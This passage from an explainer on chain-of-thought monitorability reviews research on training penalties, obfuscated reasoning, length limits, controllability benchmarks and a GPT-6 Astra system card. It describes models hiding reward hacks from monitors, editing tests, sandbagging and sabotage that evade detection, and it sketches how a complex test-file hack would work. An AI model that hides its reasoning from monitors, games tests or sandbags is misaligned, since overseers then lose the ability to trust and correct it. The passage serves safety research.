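Rewards are aligned if writing text that earns a high CoT reward pushes the model toward computation that also improves its output. For example, a grader might reward valid steps in a mathematical argument and penalize flawed ones, which is a form of process supervision (rewarding the steps of a solution as well as its result). The model more or less has to work out a valid argument to write one, which makes a correct answer more likely. The framework predicts that monitorability falls with in-conflict rewards, is unaffected by orthogonal ones, and may improve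 with aligned ones.

Kaufmann and colleagues tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, models planted a backdoor (a hidden weakness that someone could exploit later) in code, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, models tracked a sequence of coin flips to work out the coin's final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the coin. The coin task is harmless, but it requires a running record, so they could use it to study what happens to reasoning that the model depends on. They combined each task with different CoT rewards and classified each combination before training. Some experiments used full reinforcement learning, and others used in-context reinforcement learning, in which a model adapts to feedback in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed.

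As the classifications predicted, monitorability dropped on both tasks after training with in-conflict rewards but not with orthogonal or aligned ones. One in-conflict reward in the coin task penalized length, which pushed the model to abbreviate so heavily that a reader could no longer tell for certain which state an abbreviation stood for. The reasoning became less legible even though the penalty didn't target any topic.

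In-conflict rewards were also considerably harder to optimize than the others. Kaufmann and colleagues attribute this to the same tendency toward transparent reasoning, which training has to overcome before the model can earn both rewards. They think it explains why models in some earlier experiments never learned to obfuscate, even though they had an incentive to.

In the invented example, the tendency toward transparency corresponds to a small starting share of silent hacks. This gives real protection in a short run, or in one with few samples, but much less in a long one, so the finding is less reassuring than it might appear. When a light penalty on the reasoning has done no visible damage, the model may have no incentive to obfuscate, or it may have one but not yet have learned to. Training for longer is justified only if the model has no such incentive.

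### Habitual and necessary reasoning

How easily a model can drop a plan from its chain of thought depends on whether it needs to write the plan down or only tends to. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) used a similar distinction to explain why a chain of thought sometimes fails to reveal what influenced an answer. As *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their argument, the known failures came from tasks where the model could reach the answer without writing anything, so the text could be a justification added afterwards. Emmons and colleagues argue that the text becomes monitorable when the model needs it to reach the answer.

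*Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk from the research organization FAR.AI, makes the related complaint that researchers overstate unfaithfulness because they focus on tasks that don't require a chain of thought. It cites work from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and from Google DeepMind as evidence that chains of thought are more faithful on harder tasks.

The reward formula explains why a penalty removes habitual reasoning more easily than reasoning the agent needs. An agent may be able to change an expected value in a test file without planning the edit. The edit works even if the agent doesn't announce it in its reasoning, so omitting the announcement avoids the penalty and loses almost no output reward. Attempts that happen to omit it therefore get a higher total reward than attempts that include it, and training makes the omission more common.

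A more complex hack might require the agent to find out how a test program loads its files, work out which file it reads last, and write a replacement that produces plausible results for 30 tests. If the agent can't do this without writing out the steps, attempts that leave them out will avoid the monitor's penalty but mostly fail the tests and earn nothing. Writing the steps helps the agent pass but risks the penalty, so it may do better with honest work or a simpler hack.

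In practice, even a plan the model writes out of habit makes the hack more likely. Removing the plan can therefore reduce hacking for a while, until the model learns in training to hack without writing one. This may also explain part of the early improvement, in addition to the falling share of open hacks in the table.

A penalty may make even necessary reasoning hard to read, as with the abbreviated coin records. If the model can do the task without writing out its reasoning, the likely result is instead an unfaithful chain of thought that leaves the reasoning out.

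Bürger and colleagues also argue that the distinction between necessary and unnecessary reasoning is too coarse, because a model can need its chain of thought for the task but not for the behavior the monitor is meant to detect. They replace this distinction with four levels, which they illustrate with reward hacking.

At level 0, the coding task and the hack are both simple, and the model needs no written reasoning for either. At level 1, the task is hard enough that the model has to reason in writing to understand it and to realize that it can't solve it. It can then hardcode the answers to the tests without further thought. At level 2, considerations about hacking influence the written reasoning at various points, but no part of the reasoning is devoted to hacking. At level 3, the hack is so complex that planning it takes many consecutive steps of the model's computation.

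Level 1 may be the most misleading case for a developer. The agent writes pages of reasoning about the bug, all of which it needs, and then hacks. Deleting the reasoning would show that the agent depends on it, yet the agent could leave out the part that matters for monitoring without performing any worse. In the excerpt from OpenAI's penalized agent, a long, plausible diagnosis comes before the edited test. That would fit this description, though nobody has measured whether the agent needed the diagnosis.

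Bürger and colleagues also measured failures at levels 1 and 2, using harmless tasks. In the clearest case, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B had to give each patient one of 10 thyroid diagnoses. The researchers kept cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of being correct without a chain of thought. They then sampled chains of thought with and without a single fact about the patient and compared how often the model was right. For example, if it is right 50% of the time with the fact and 40% without it, the fact must have influenced at least (50 − 40) / 50 = 20% of the correct answers.

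By this measure, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers, and another clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought almost never mentioned either influence. The researchers also added the fact after the model had settled on an answer, keeping the earlier reasoning fixed. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the other attribute, so most of the influence had passed through the reasoning without being given there as a reason.

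These results are evidence against the claim that necessary reasoning is always monitorable. They are weaker evidence about plans to hack, because a slight bias in a diagnosis is very different from a sequence of deliberate edits. Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to work at level 3 when the required planning is long enough, except in models under direct optimization pressure. A penalty on the reasoning applies such pressure.

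It is still unclear how many real hacks reach level 3. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe harms would require extended planning, but that some dangerous actions will not. They also expect fewer tasks to require written reasoning as models learn to do more without it. A penalty that was harmless for one model could therefore lead to concealment in its successor, even on the same tasks and with the same monitor.

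### Can a developer know the category before training?

The framework is most useful if developers can classify a pair of rewards before training. For some rewards, they can do this by inspection. A rule about capital letters excludes no content, so it is orthogonal regardless of the task. A reward for keeping to one language is probably orthogonal too, as long as the model can express everything it needs in that language.

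A limit on length is harder to classify because the category depends on the size of the limit. If the model can fit its useful reasoning into 500 words, a limit of 1,000 words doesn't make monitoring harder, but a limit of 100 words may force the model to leave out or compress steps. Korbak and colleagues had already suggested that length penalties might lead models to cut important steps. To classify a limit, the developer would have to know how much text the model needs, which varies by task and changes during training.

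A penalty on written plans to hack is even harder to classify. Under the paper's definition, the rewards conflict if the text is not allowed to describe the computation that earns a high output reward. This is true when the agent needs to hack to score well. If the agent can fix the bug reliably, an honest description of a genuine fix earns both rewards, so they don't conflict. In the invented example, raising the pass rate of genuine work from 20% to 95% could change the category even if the penalty and the monitor stayed the same.

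The category therefore depends on the penalty, the tasks and the model. A large training set will contain tasks the agent can solve and tasks it can only hack, so the same penalty may be aligned on some and in conflict on others. The category may also change during a run, because some conflicts disappear as the agent becomes more competent and new ones appear when it discovers a new hack.

A developer who knew about every available hack could classify the tasks correctly, but could also fix the tasks and would then have little use for the penalty. The penalty is attractive mainly because of hacks the developer doesn't know about, and those hacks also make the classification unreliable. It is probably safest to assume that a penalty on describing some misbehavior is in conflict with the task reward wherever the misbehavior increases that reward. A developer has little reason to use the penalty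 anywhere else.

Kaufmann and colleagues chose the tasks and both rewards in their experiments, so they knew which computation the output reward required. The framework predicted the results under those conditions, which is good evidence for the mechanism. It is weaker evidence that a developer could apply the framework to thousands of coding environments with unknown flaws. To test that, someone would have to classify environments they hadn't designed, record their predictions, and then train models in them.

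The framework also doesn't guarantee that reasoning will be monitorable when there is no conflict. It assumes the reasoning is transparent at the start, and it covers only cases in which the model does its important computation in the chain of thought. In Yan and Hewitt's experiments, which fall outside those limits, the models received no CoT reward that could conflict with the output reward, and monitors still missed most of the hacks.

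In the coding task, the flawed reward gave credit to solutions that passed only some of the tests. In some runs, two models' chains of thought shrank to phrases as short as "Output code". On the word-limit task, the researchers also removed the limit from the instructions so that the reward no longer contradicted the prompt, but monitorability did not improve on average.

Another of their tests separates reasoning that helps a hack from reasoning that reveals it. They took chains of thought from models that had learned to write overlong answers and gave them to the original model, which had never received the flawed reward. Some stated openly that longer answers score better, while others only listed many topics to cover. The original model exceeded the length limit at nearly the same rate with either kind. The lists contributed to the hack, but a monitor would not necessarily recognize them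 as part of one, and the models had not learned to write them from a penalty.

A developer could still get a rough answer before training by measuring the quantities in the invented example. They would sample the untrained agent's attempts at tasks that have an independent check for hacking, then estimate how often honest work and unannounced hacks each pass, and how often the monitor flags each. If unannounced hacks already receive more reward than honest work, the rewards conflict on those tasks.

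Finding no silent hacks would be weaker evidence. If 10,000 attempts contain none, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000. With the rewards in the example, silent hacks starting at that rate would overtake genuine work in the fifth round.

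## Later training experiments, with penalties on the reasoning or only on the output

Since OpenAI's experiment, several groups have penalized some feature of a model's reasoning during training and then examined both the reasoning and the model's behavior. Others have penalized only the output. OpenAI had proposed leaving the reasoning ungraded in this way to keep it monitorable, but in some of these experiments the reasoning still became less informative.

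### Penalties on words the model needs

OpenAI's agent could edit a test without first writing about it, so the experiment did not show how a penalty affects reasoning that a model depends on. Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, studied this with small models of 3 to 7 billion parameters. They chose tasks that the models solve much better with written steps: multiplying two numbers, tracking a coin through a series of flips, and answering questions about what the characters in a story believe. They forbade certain words that the models would normally use to keep track of the problem. The models earned a reward for a correct answer and lost some of it when a text search found those words in the reasoning.

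The models learned to replace many of the forbidden words with other wording and kept solving the tasks in the same way. To check that the new wording served the same function as the old, the researchers inserted a fixed entry at the start of the coin-tracking reasoning, regardless of what had happened to the coin. Accuracy fell from 98% to about 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Inserting the same line without an entry left accuracy at 98%. In the story task, the models also replaced characters' names that had never come up in training, so they had learned something more general than a list of substitutions.

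This is evidence that models can keep doing necessary reasoning when its vocabulary is penalized. But the forbidden words were harmless, the models had no hack to hide, and only one of three coin-flip runs learned the substitution in the time allowed. A text search is also a much weaker monitor than a language model. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, note that the reasoning in this experiment stayed legible, and found that models have far more difficulty learning to reason inside text that appears to be about something else.

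### Rewards for evading or helping a monitor

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe a case closer to OpenAI's. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on short Python problems to pass the visible tests while evading a monitor that read its chain of thought. From this training they picked a version of the model that often hacked and hid the hacking. Judged by hidden tests, 86.3% of its attempts were hacks and 11.2% were real solutions. The monitor flagged 1.4% of the hacks and 2.9% of the other attempts.

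In 1,000 attempts, this would mean flags on 12 of the 863 hacks and on 4 of the other 137 attempts. About 75% of flagged attempts would then be hacks, compared with 86% of unflagged ones, so a developer would do slightly worse by trusting the flags than by ignoring them.

The researchers selected this version because it concealed its hacks, so it shows that concealment can happen but not how often. They then tried to repair it with further training that rewarded reasoning for being informative about the output, without feedback from a monitor. Over five runs, hacking fell to 26.6% on average and the monitor's recall rose to 37.4%. The training partly reversed the concealment, but the monitor still missed most of the remaining hacks.

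*Reasoning Under Pressure* (MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compared several incentives and found smaller or less consistent effects for some of them. Such comparisons are difficult because a penalty can make a model worse at its task, which may change how easy it is to monitor. Zhou and Tao report that MacDermott and colleagues controlled for accuracy and still found that training a model adversarially made it harder to monitor.

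Rewarding models for helping a monitor reach the correct verdict had less effect than penalizing them. Anwar and colleagues, citing MacDermott's study, report that the gains in earlier work were limited and inconsistent. They suggest that a right-or-wrong signal gives a model little guidance about how its reasoning should change. A penalty may give no better guidance, but it is probably easier to respond to, because a model can often avoid being flagged by leaving something out, whereas to help a monitor it has to find the right thing to add.

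MacDermott and colleagues also penalized the number of words in the reasoning. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, report that this had no consistent effect on monitorability. The models gamed the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so a simple word counter may have counted very few words.

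### Different behavior behind the same monitor score

In their experiment with penalties on settling early, Zhou and Tao could distinguish runs with the same monitor score because they classified the programs themselves. They judged each run by the model after 120 training steps rather than by its best version. At that point they collected 128 attempts and ran each program on one test the model had seen and on others it had not.

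Each attempt was labeled genuine if it passed all the tests, a hack if it passed the visible test but failed a hidden one, and a capability failure if it was a well-formed program that failed the visible test. A fourth label was for unusable output, which no run produced. One version of the penalty checked for early settling at five points in the reasoning, and the other checked at only one.

| Training run | Genuine | Hack | Capability failure | Median early-settling score |
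|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 0% | 98.4% | 1.6% | 1 |
| Five-point penalty, run 1 | 42.2% | 15.6% | 42.2% | 0 |
| Five-point penalty, run 2 | 0.8% | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0 |
| Five-point penalty, run 3 | 3.1% | 88.3% | 8.6% | 0 |
| One-point penalty, run 1 | 0.8% | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0 |
| One-point penalty, run 2 | 30.5% | 13.3% | 56.2% | 0 |
| One-point penalty, run 3 | 34.4% | 9.4% | 56.2% | 0 |

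In the three runs with little hacking, around half of the attempts failed even the visible test, so a low hacking rate did not mean that the model was solving most of its problems. The model still solved some problems, though. Between 70% and 79% of the programs that passed the visible test also passed the hidden tests, compared with at most 3.4% in the runs dominated by hacking. Zhou and Tao also read 90 of the failed programs and judged 88 to be real attempts at a general solution.

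The penalty may therefore have preserved honest work in these three runs, or it may only have delayed the hacking. The other three penalized runs moved into heavy hacking at steps 40, 54 and 96, and nobody knows what the low-hacking runs would have done after step 120. The labels could also be wrong, because a program with enough hardcoded answers could pass the few hidden tests and count as genuine.

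Before training, Zhou and Tao checked whether each monitor could separate 128 hacks from 128 genuine solutions. They measured how often a randomly chosen hack scored higher than a randomly chosen solution, where guessing would give 0.5. The early-settling monitors reached 0.75 and 0.73. A language model that read the problem, the reasoning and the code reached only 0.505 because it gave both groups almost the same high suspicion score, so they left it out of the training runs.

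A probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations, had the best result in this preliminary check, 0.775. But during training, the software applied the probe at a different position, after an added question about whether the model had answered truthfully. Its score there was near zero from the first step, so it penalized almost nothing, and hacks made up 95% to 97% of attempts in all three runs. A developer looking only at the score might have concluded that the model was behaving well, when the monitor wasn't working.

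### How a penalty on the output reaches the reasoning

OpenAI proposed output-only supervision as a safeguard. The grader sees the model's actions and answer but not its chain of thought, so in principle the model can write down its plan to hack without losing reward. Developers have not always managed to hide the chain of thought from the grader. Even when it is hidden, Drori, Marks and colleagues (2025) identified two ways a penalty on the output can change the reasoning, in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*.

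One way that penalizing only the output can affect the reasoning is through generalization. The same network writes both, so training it to produce safe-looking output can teach it to write safe-looking text in general. If a model loses reward whenever its final message admits to a shortcut, it may become less inclined to mention shortcuts anywhere, including in its reasoning.

The other is reinforcement through the order of the text. The model writes its reasoning first and bases its output on it, so innocent reasoning tends to lead to an innocent output. Because ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces every token of a successful attempt, rewarding an innocent output also reinforces the reasoning before it.

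Suppose an agent always takes a shortcut and mentions it in half its chains of thought. The agent admits the shortcut in its final message 60% of the time when its reasoning mentions it, and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A message without an admission gets a reward of 1 and any other message gets 0, so the average reward is 0.4 when the reasoning mentions the shortcut and 0.9 when it doesn't. Under the multiplication rule from the previous section, the share of chains of thought that mention the shortcut falls from 50% to 31% after one round and to 8% after three, although the grader never reads them and the agent still takes the shortcut every time.

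This pressure exists only because the message tends to repeat what is in the reasoning. If the model learns to leave the shortcut out of its message whatever its reasoning says, reasoning that mentions the shortcut earns the same reward as reasoning that doesn't, and the pressure disappears. The habit of writing safe-looking text could still spread, so the two mechanisms need different remedies.

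Early experiments in this project used Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on text puzzles. In one puzzle, the model had to infer from examples which objects would activate a detector, then answer with a short explanation. The researchers penalized the word "detector" only in the explanation. The word also became rarer in the reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared, even though it was relevant to the puzzle.

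Another task was closer to reward hacking. The model had access to a command line and a small program that checked its answer against a stored one. The researchers had changed the stored answer so that no honest solution could match it. To succeed, the model had to read the stored answer in the program or alter the program. The researchers penalized the phrase "ground truth", the name of the stored answer, in the text that accompanied the model's commands. The phrase almost vanished from the chain of thought, but the model kept using the stored answer and succeeded as often as before.

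The result also held when the researchers replaced the word penalty with a language model judge that checked whether the visible output talked about reading the checking program. During training, the penalized model talked about reading the program less in both its output and its reasoning. In many attempts, it claimed that it could not read the program while reading it in the same turn. The success rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty, so concealment seemed to make the model less successful. But one run that lasted four times as long reached 87%, above the 82.6% average of the shorter runs, which suggests that this effect may shrink with more training.

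These small experiments are good evidence that a penalty on the output can remove words from the reasoning. They can't show whether the penalty would also have reduced cheating, because the command-line task gave the model no honest way to succeed.

### Separating the reasoning from the output

Drori and colleagues introduced a mitigation for each mechanism. They report that the mitigations improved the tradeoff between monitorability and task performance compared with ordinary training, so developers may not have to give up one for the other.

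One approach from the early experiments can weaken the generalization mechanism by training two models together, one to write the reasoning and the other to write the output. Because the models share no parameters, a habit learned by the output model can't spread to the reasoning model through them. This sometimes kept the word "detector" in the reasoning, but the results varied a great deal between runs. Some variation is expected because the reasoning model still gets more reward when its text leads the other model to an acceptable output.

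To block that second effect, a developer has to control which tokens each reward or penalty affects. The reward for solving the task could apply to the whole attempt, while the penalty for what the output says applied only to the output tokens. In the example above, reasoning that mentioned the shortcut would then no longer be penalized when the final message admitted it. Anwar and colleagues use a similar separation for a different purpose. Their repair method applies the reward for informative reasoning only to the reasoning, and a limit on changes in behavior only to the output.

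Neither remedy stops both mechanisms. When the penalty applies only to output tokens, behavior that a single network learns in its output can still spread to its reasoning, and two separate networks are still trained on a shared reward. A developer who wants to stop both probably has to combine the remedies, which makes training more complicated.

### Obfuscation on new tasks and ordinary training

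*Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks* (Mitrani Hadida, Bhanji and colleagues, 2026) is evidence that obfuscated reasoning may spread beyond the tasks used in training. According to Zhou and Tao's summary, training that supervised only the output produced obfuscation that carried over to other tasks. This matters because a developer might tolerate obfuscation that stayed within a few training tasks. Skaf and colleagues had found a narrower spread in their story task, which penalized the reasoning directly. The model replaced new names there too, but it was still doing the same type of task.

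Output rewards can also fail without either of Drori and colleagues' mechanisms. Yan and Hewitt's experiments with flawed rewards, described earlier for word limits and coding, included a third task in which models scored two answers, one written by Google's Gemini and one by Anthropic's Claude. People had rated the answers equally good, but the reward favored Gemini. All three models learned the bias and showed it in at least 93% of cases. Their reasoning rarely discussed which model had written an answer, and a more capable monitor caught no more of the bias than a weak one. Nothing in the reward discouraged the models from mentioning the bias, but they never needed to mention it.

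Training on outputs does not always have this effect. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, trained two small models on mathematics, code, science and instruction-following tasks, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. They tested monitorability mainly by adding hints to questions and checking whether a monitor could tell from the reasoning when a hint had changed the answer. They used the scoring method from OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability*, where 1 is a perfect score.

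In the first 300 training steps, the best monitorability scores were 0.06 to 0.17 higher than before training, depending on the training data. The next 500 steps changed them by between −0.04 and +0.09. Instruction-following data and a diverse mix of tasks helped the most. But science training reduced one model's monitorability on code, and getting better at a task did not reliably make a model easier to monitor.

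Xiong and colleagues link the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, rather than to answers that depended more on the reasoning. A model that pays closer attention to its prompt is more likely to mention a hint in it, but may not mention a flaw in its grader that it learned about during training. The models in Yan and Hewitt's experiments usually did not mention such flaws.

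### Length penalties

Baker and colleagues also list weaker pressures on the chain of thought: penalties on its length, user preferences over summaries of it, fine-tuning on curated examples, and fixing only the hacks that a monitor finds. Length penalties are attractive because long reasoning is slow and expensive, but in Kaufmann and colleagues' coin task, a length penalty made the model's records ambiguous.

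Lewis-Lim and colleagues tested realistic methods for shortening reasoning on three open models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. One method cut off any response longer than a fixed limit. Another put a target length in the prompt and penalized deviations from it. A third compared several responses to the same problem and rewarded correct ones for being shorter than the others. All the training problems came from mathematics competitions.

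The researchers then tested whether a monitor could detect an outside influence on the models' answers. In one test, users asked for advice, and their message or another document revealed their views. A monitor reading the chain of thought had to tell whether the model had adapted its answer to those views. No trained model's monitorability score fell by more than 0.08, on a scale from 0 to 1, even though some chains of thought were up to 70% shorter. The models still opened by describing the user and relating the answer to what the user believed.

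The other test added a sentence to a medical question, such as a claim that most colleagues favor a particular wrong answer. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less. The scores of all three models trained with the tightest target, 512 tokens, fell by more than 0.2, one of them from 0.87 to 0.62. The size of the drop depended more on how much training had shortened a model's usual reasoning than on how many words were left. One model scored 0.49 even though its chains of thought were longer than those of another model that scored 0.83.

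The shortened reasoning failed in two ways. One model often stopped mentioning the misleading sentence and gave a medical argument for the same wrong answer. When this model gave the suggested answer, the monitor judged that it had ignored the sentence in 40% of cases, compared with 6% before training. Another model still mentioned its colleagues' opinion, but more often presented it as agreeing with the model's own medical conclusion. These omissions resemble obfuscation, although the penalty applied only to length.

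Lewis-Lim and colleagues separately measured how much a model's reasoning on one question helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions. This measure fell significantly in 11 of 15 settings, mostly because the trained models had become less consistent. For example, one model originally based its diabetes predictions on glucose levels, and its reasoning reflected this. After training, its reasoning still listed glucose as the main factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably.

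Anwar and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model, to shorten its reasoning, and found a modest decline in how well a reader could follow it. A language model rated the chains of thought for completeness and legibility on a scale from 0 to 4. After 200 training steps, the combined rating had fallen from 3.79 to 3.48 on difficult science questions and from 3.87 to 3.63 on competition mathematics. These ratings don't measure whether a monitor would catch misbehavior.

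Together with the null result from MacDermott and colleagues, these experiments suggest that moderate length penalties often do little harm but extreme ones are risky. None of this evidence comes from coding agents that hide hacks in long tasks, where a short chain of thought could leave out much more. Longer reasoning doesn't guarantee better monitorability either, since Xiong and colleagues found that allowing longer responses during training may reduce the gains in monitorability.

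### Summaries, curated reasoning and selective fixes

User preferences could affect a model's reasoning if a developer shows people a summary of the chain of thought and trains on their ratings. A user who sees "the model looked for a way around the tests" will probably give a lower rating than one who sees an account of careful debugging. Training on these ratings would therefore reward reasoning that produces a pleasant summary, even though the raters never read the chain of thought itself.

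Korbak and colleagues describe two related ways that training can affect a model's reasoning. First, people who rate answers may also see the reasoning, and their reactions to it can influence a reward model that later grades only answers. Second, even if nobody sees the reasoning, rewarding answers that look good can affect it through shared parameters. Drori and colleagues' experiments support the second possibility, but they used a consistent penalty aimed at one feature of the output. Ordinary user ratings depend on many things, so their effect on the reasoning is likely to be weaker and harder to measure.

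Fine-tuning on curated reasoning can favor silent hacks in the same way as the transcript filtering described in the previous section. But the effect depends on what developers select, and they can also use the technique to make reasoning more open. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) tests whether fine-tuning on screened chains of thought can improve monitorability by comparing three fine-tuned models with their original versions.

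Yan and Hewitt tested a related method. After a first training run with a flawed reward, they showed a language model a selection of outputs with their scores and asked it to describe what the reward favored. In a second run, they put this description in the prompt for half of the attempts, but trained the model on the reasoning and outputs as if the description had not been there, so that it learned to state the goal without being told. On average, the share of hacks that the monitor flagged rose from 18% to 85%. The share of attempts in which the models hacked fell only from 87% to 79%, so the method mainly made the models more open about hacking. A drawback was that the monitor also flagged more of the models that had trained on a correct reward, especially in the task of scoring two answers.

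Fixing only the bugs that a monitor catches can lower its recall, even though this involves no grading or imitation of reasoning. Suppose an environment has two bugs, and each accounts for 20 hacks in 100 runs. The agent nearly always states its plan when it uses the first bug, and the monitor flags 19 of those 20 hacks. The agent never states its plan to use the second, and the monitor flags none of those hacks. Recall is 19 out of 40, or 48%. If the developer reads the flagged runs and fixes the first bug, recall falls to zero, even if the agent uses the second bug no more than before.

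The fix halved the hacking, but the next model will train in an environment where the only hacks that earn a reward are those that models tend not to mention in their chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues describe this as possible evolutionary pressure on the chain of thought over several training runs. A developer can reduce this pressure by also looking for bugs in runs the monitor did not flag, for example by running hidden tests on a random sample of them.

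## How well models can act without showing their reasoning

Penalizing a model for writing out plans to hack favors hacks that its chain of thought (CoT) doesn't reveal, but training can reinforce these only if the model can produce them. A model might work out a hack internally and write little or nothing about it, or it might write reasoning that hides the hack from a reader. Researchers therefore measure how much a model can do without a CoT and how well it can change its CoT when told to, an ability they call CoT controllability.

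Researchers measure what a model can do without a chain of thought by having it answer immediately. The most informative tasks need a very short answer, such as a single number, because a model that can write a long answer can reason within it. A coding agent could also reason in the commands and comments it writes. Researchers can express the result as a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time.

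### The CoT-Control benchmark

In March 2026, OpenAI and researchers from three universities released CoT-Control, a benchmark for controllability. It has more than 13,000 tasks, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*. Each task combines a problem from an existing benchmark, such as a graduate-level science question or a bug in real software, with one instruction about the chain of thought. The model might have to write only in lowercase, add a certain word to every sentence, or answer a genetics question without using the word "chromosome". The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

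All 13 models in the study did badly. OpenAI reports a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for the "current frontier" models it tested. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a higher maximum, 36.1%, for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and puts most models below 10%. OpenAI may have left Claude 3.7 Sonnet out of its range because the model was about a year old by then and no longer "current". But Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* includes that model among the 13 and still gives 15.4% as the maximum, so this explanation is uncertain.

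The models did much better when the instruction applied to their final output, scoring from 37.8% to 69.3%. They usually understood the instructions about their reasoning and often noticed they were breaking them. In one case The Decoder describes, GPT-5.2 had to avoid the word "XOR", remarked that it had already written it, and then used it four more times.

Controllability increased with model size in two families of open-weight models, though the gains were smaller among the largest models. It decreased when models reasoned for longer. One likely reason is that each additional sentence is another chance to break the rule. If a model had a 99% chance of following the rule in each sentence, independently of the others, it would follow the rule for 10 sentences in a row about 90% of the time, but for 100 sentences only about 37% of the time.

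Reinforcement learning had the largest reported effect on controllability, which fell more than tenfold as OLMo-3-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, trained on mathematics. OpenAI took these results as good news for monitoring because they suggested that models might also be unable to disguise their reasoning.

Telling the models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points. The researchers also used a program to search for prompts that increased control, but the improvement carried over poorly to new types of instruction. More capable models tended to mention the instruction in their reasoning even when told not to, and a monitor could easily detect these mentions.

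The study didn't test whether training could raise the scores, but METR (2026) did, by fine-tuning four open models from the GPT-OSS and Qwen families. Their scores on ReasonIF, another test of whether models follow instructions about their reasoning, rose substantially by the first checkpoint. All four also improved on CoT-Control, which METR had held out for testing, and the GPT-OSS models improved more than the Qwen models. Training could therefore raise controllability even in models that already existed when OpenAI published its results.

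### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra followed CoT-Control instructions in 60.9% of chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 16.1%, and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. The improvement was consistent across three sets of questions and eight types of instruction.

The comparison uses chains of thought of similar length because short ones are easier to control and Astra tends to write less than Sol. Because length affects the scores, these figures can't be compared directly with the 0.3% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which applied to chains of thought of 10,000 characters, or roughly 2,500 tokens. The results for Astra cover only question answering, not coding agents, although OpenAI found that scores on these questions closely tracked scores on the full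 benchmark.

Two examples in the system card show why a high score can mean different things. In one, the models had to solve a physics problem while alternating uppercase and lowercase letters. Astra did this throughout its calculation, but a reader can still follow every step, just as they could under a rule about writing in capitals.

In the other example, the models had to identify an official from a nickname while thinking about anything except the question. Astra's chain of thought described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug, and showed nothing about how it reached the correct answer. But the question probably required only recalling a fact, so Astra may have had no reasoning to hide. To do the same with a harder problem, it would have to solve the problem without using its chain of thought, or encode its reasoning in the description.

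With its reasoning switched off, Astra could do a much wider range of tasks than earlier models, including ones that required it to answer immediately with a number. OpenAI cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, suggesting that the time horizon without a chain of thought may have grown about tenfold. If an earlier model could handle tasks that take a person three minutes, a tenfold increase would mean tasks of about half an hour. OpenAI doesn't plan to offer Astra with its reasoning switched off, but a model can also write very little reasoning when it is switched on.

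OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can encode its reasoning in unrelated text. When a task required written reasoning, Astra did not seem able to hide it.

### What monitors still catch

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol and less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. OpenAI ran the tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* on both models, without telling either to evade the monitor. A monitor that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra at most chain-of-thought lengths, though the gap narrowed as the chains got longer. A monitor that read only the actions did better on Astra, but one with access to everything still did worse at most lengths.

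Most of the decline came from Astra writing shorter chains of thought, some of them empty or nearly empty. In a few tests, the content also changed. On some medical questions, a patient's stated opinion influenced Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification.

On a set of impossible coding tasks, Astra often described a reward-hacking workaround as ordinary code modularization (dividing a program into separate parts). Sol described the same kind of step more explicitly, as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate obfuscation, and says it is fairly confident that no significant direct pressure came from grading the chain of thought. If OpenAI is right, Astra's hacks, like those of Yan and Hewitt's models, are hard to recognize in the reasoning even though no penalty trained the models to hide them.

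The better results from monitoring actions are less encouraging than they look. Astra's final answers acknowledged outside influences more openly in some tests. But in one sabotage test, Astra's actions were easier to catch than Sol's only because Astra hid leaked information less skillfully.

OpenAI also ran adversarial tests, in which it told the models to evade monitoring. Astra could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being caught by monitors designed to detect this, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without being caught by monitors that read its chain of thought. A sensitive monitor that could read the whole transcript, including the actions, caught nearly all the sabotage. In another test, OpenAI told Astra that a monitor would read its chain of thought but did not tell it to evade the monitor. In some cases Astra then wrote much less and occasionally escaped detection.

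Critics and OpenAI's own staff disagree with the company more about how alarming these findings are than about the findings themselves. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a post on LessWrong, praises OpenAI's openness but argues that the company is downplaying how much monitorability it has lost. The Stack reported that Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote OpenAI's optimistic article in March, said he was "deeply worried" by the trend because chain-of-thought monitoring has no good substitute yet. According to thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI found that the later GPT-6.2 Astra was sometimes better at evading this type of monitoring than GPT-6 Astra.

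### Why reinforcement learning can push controllability both ways

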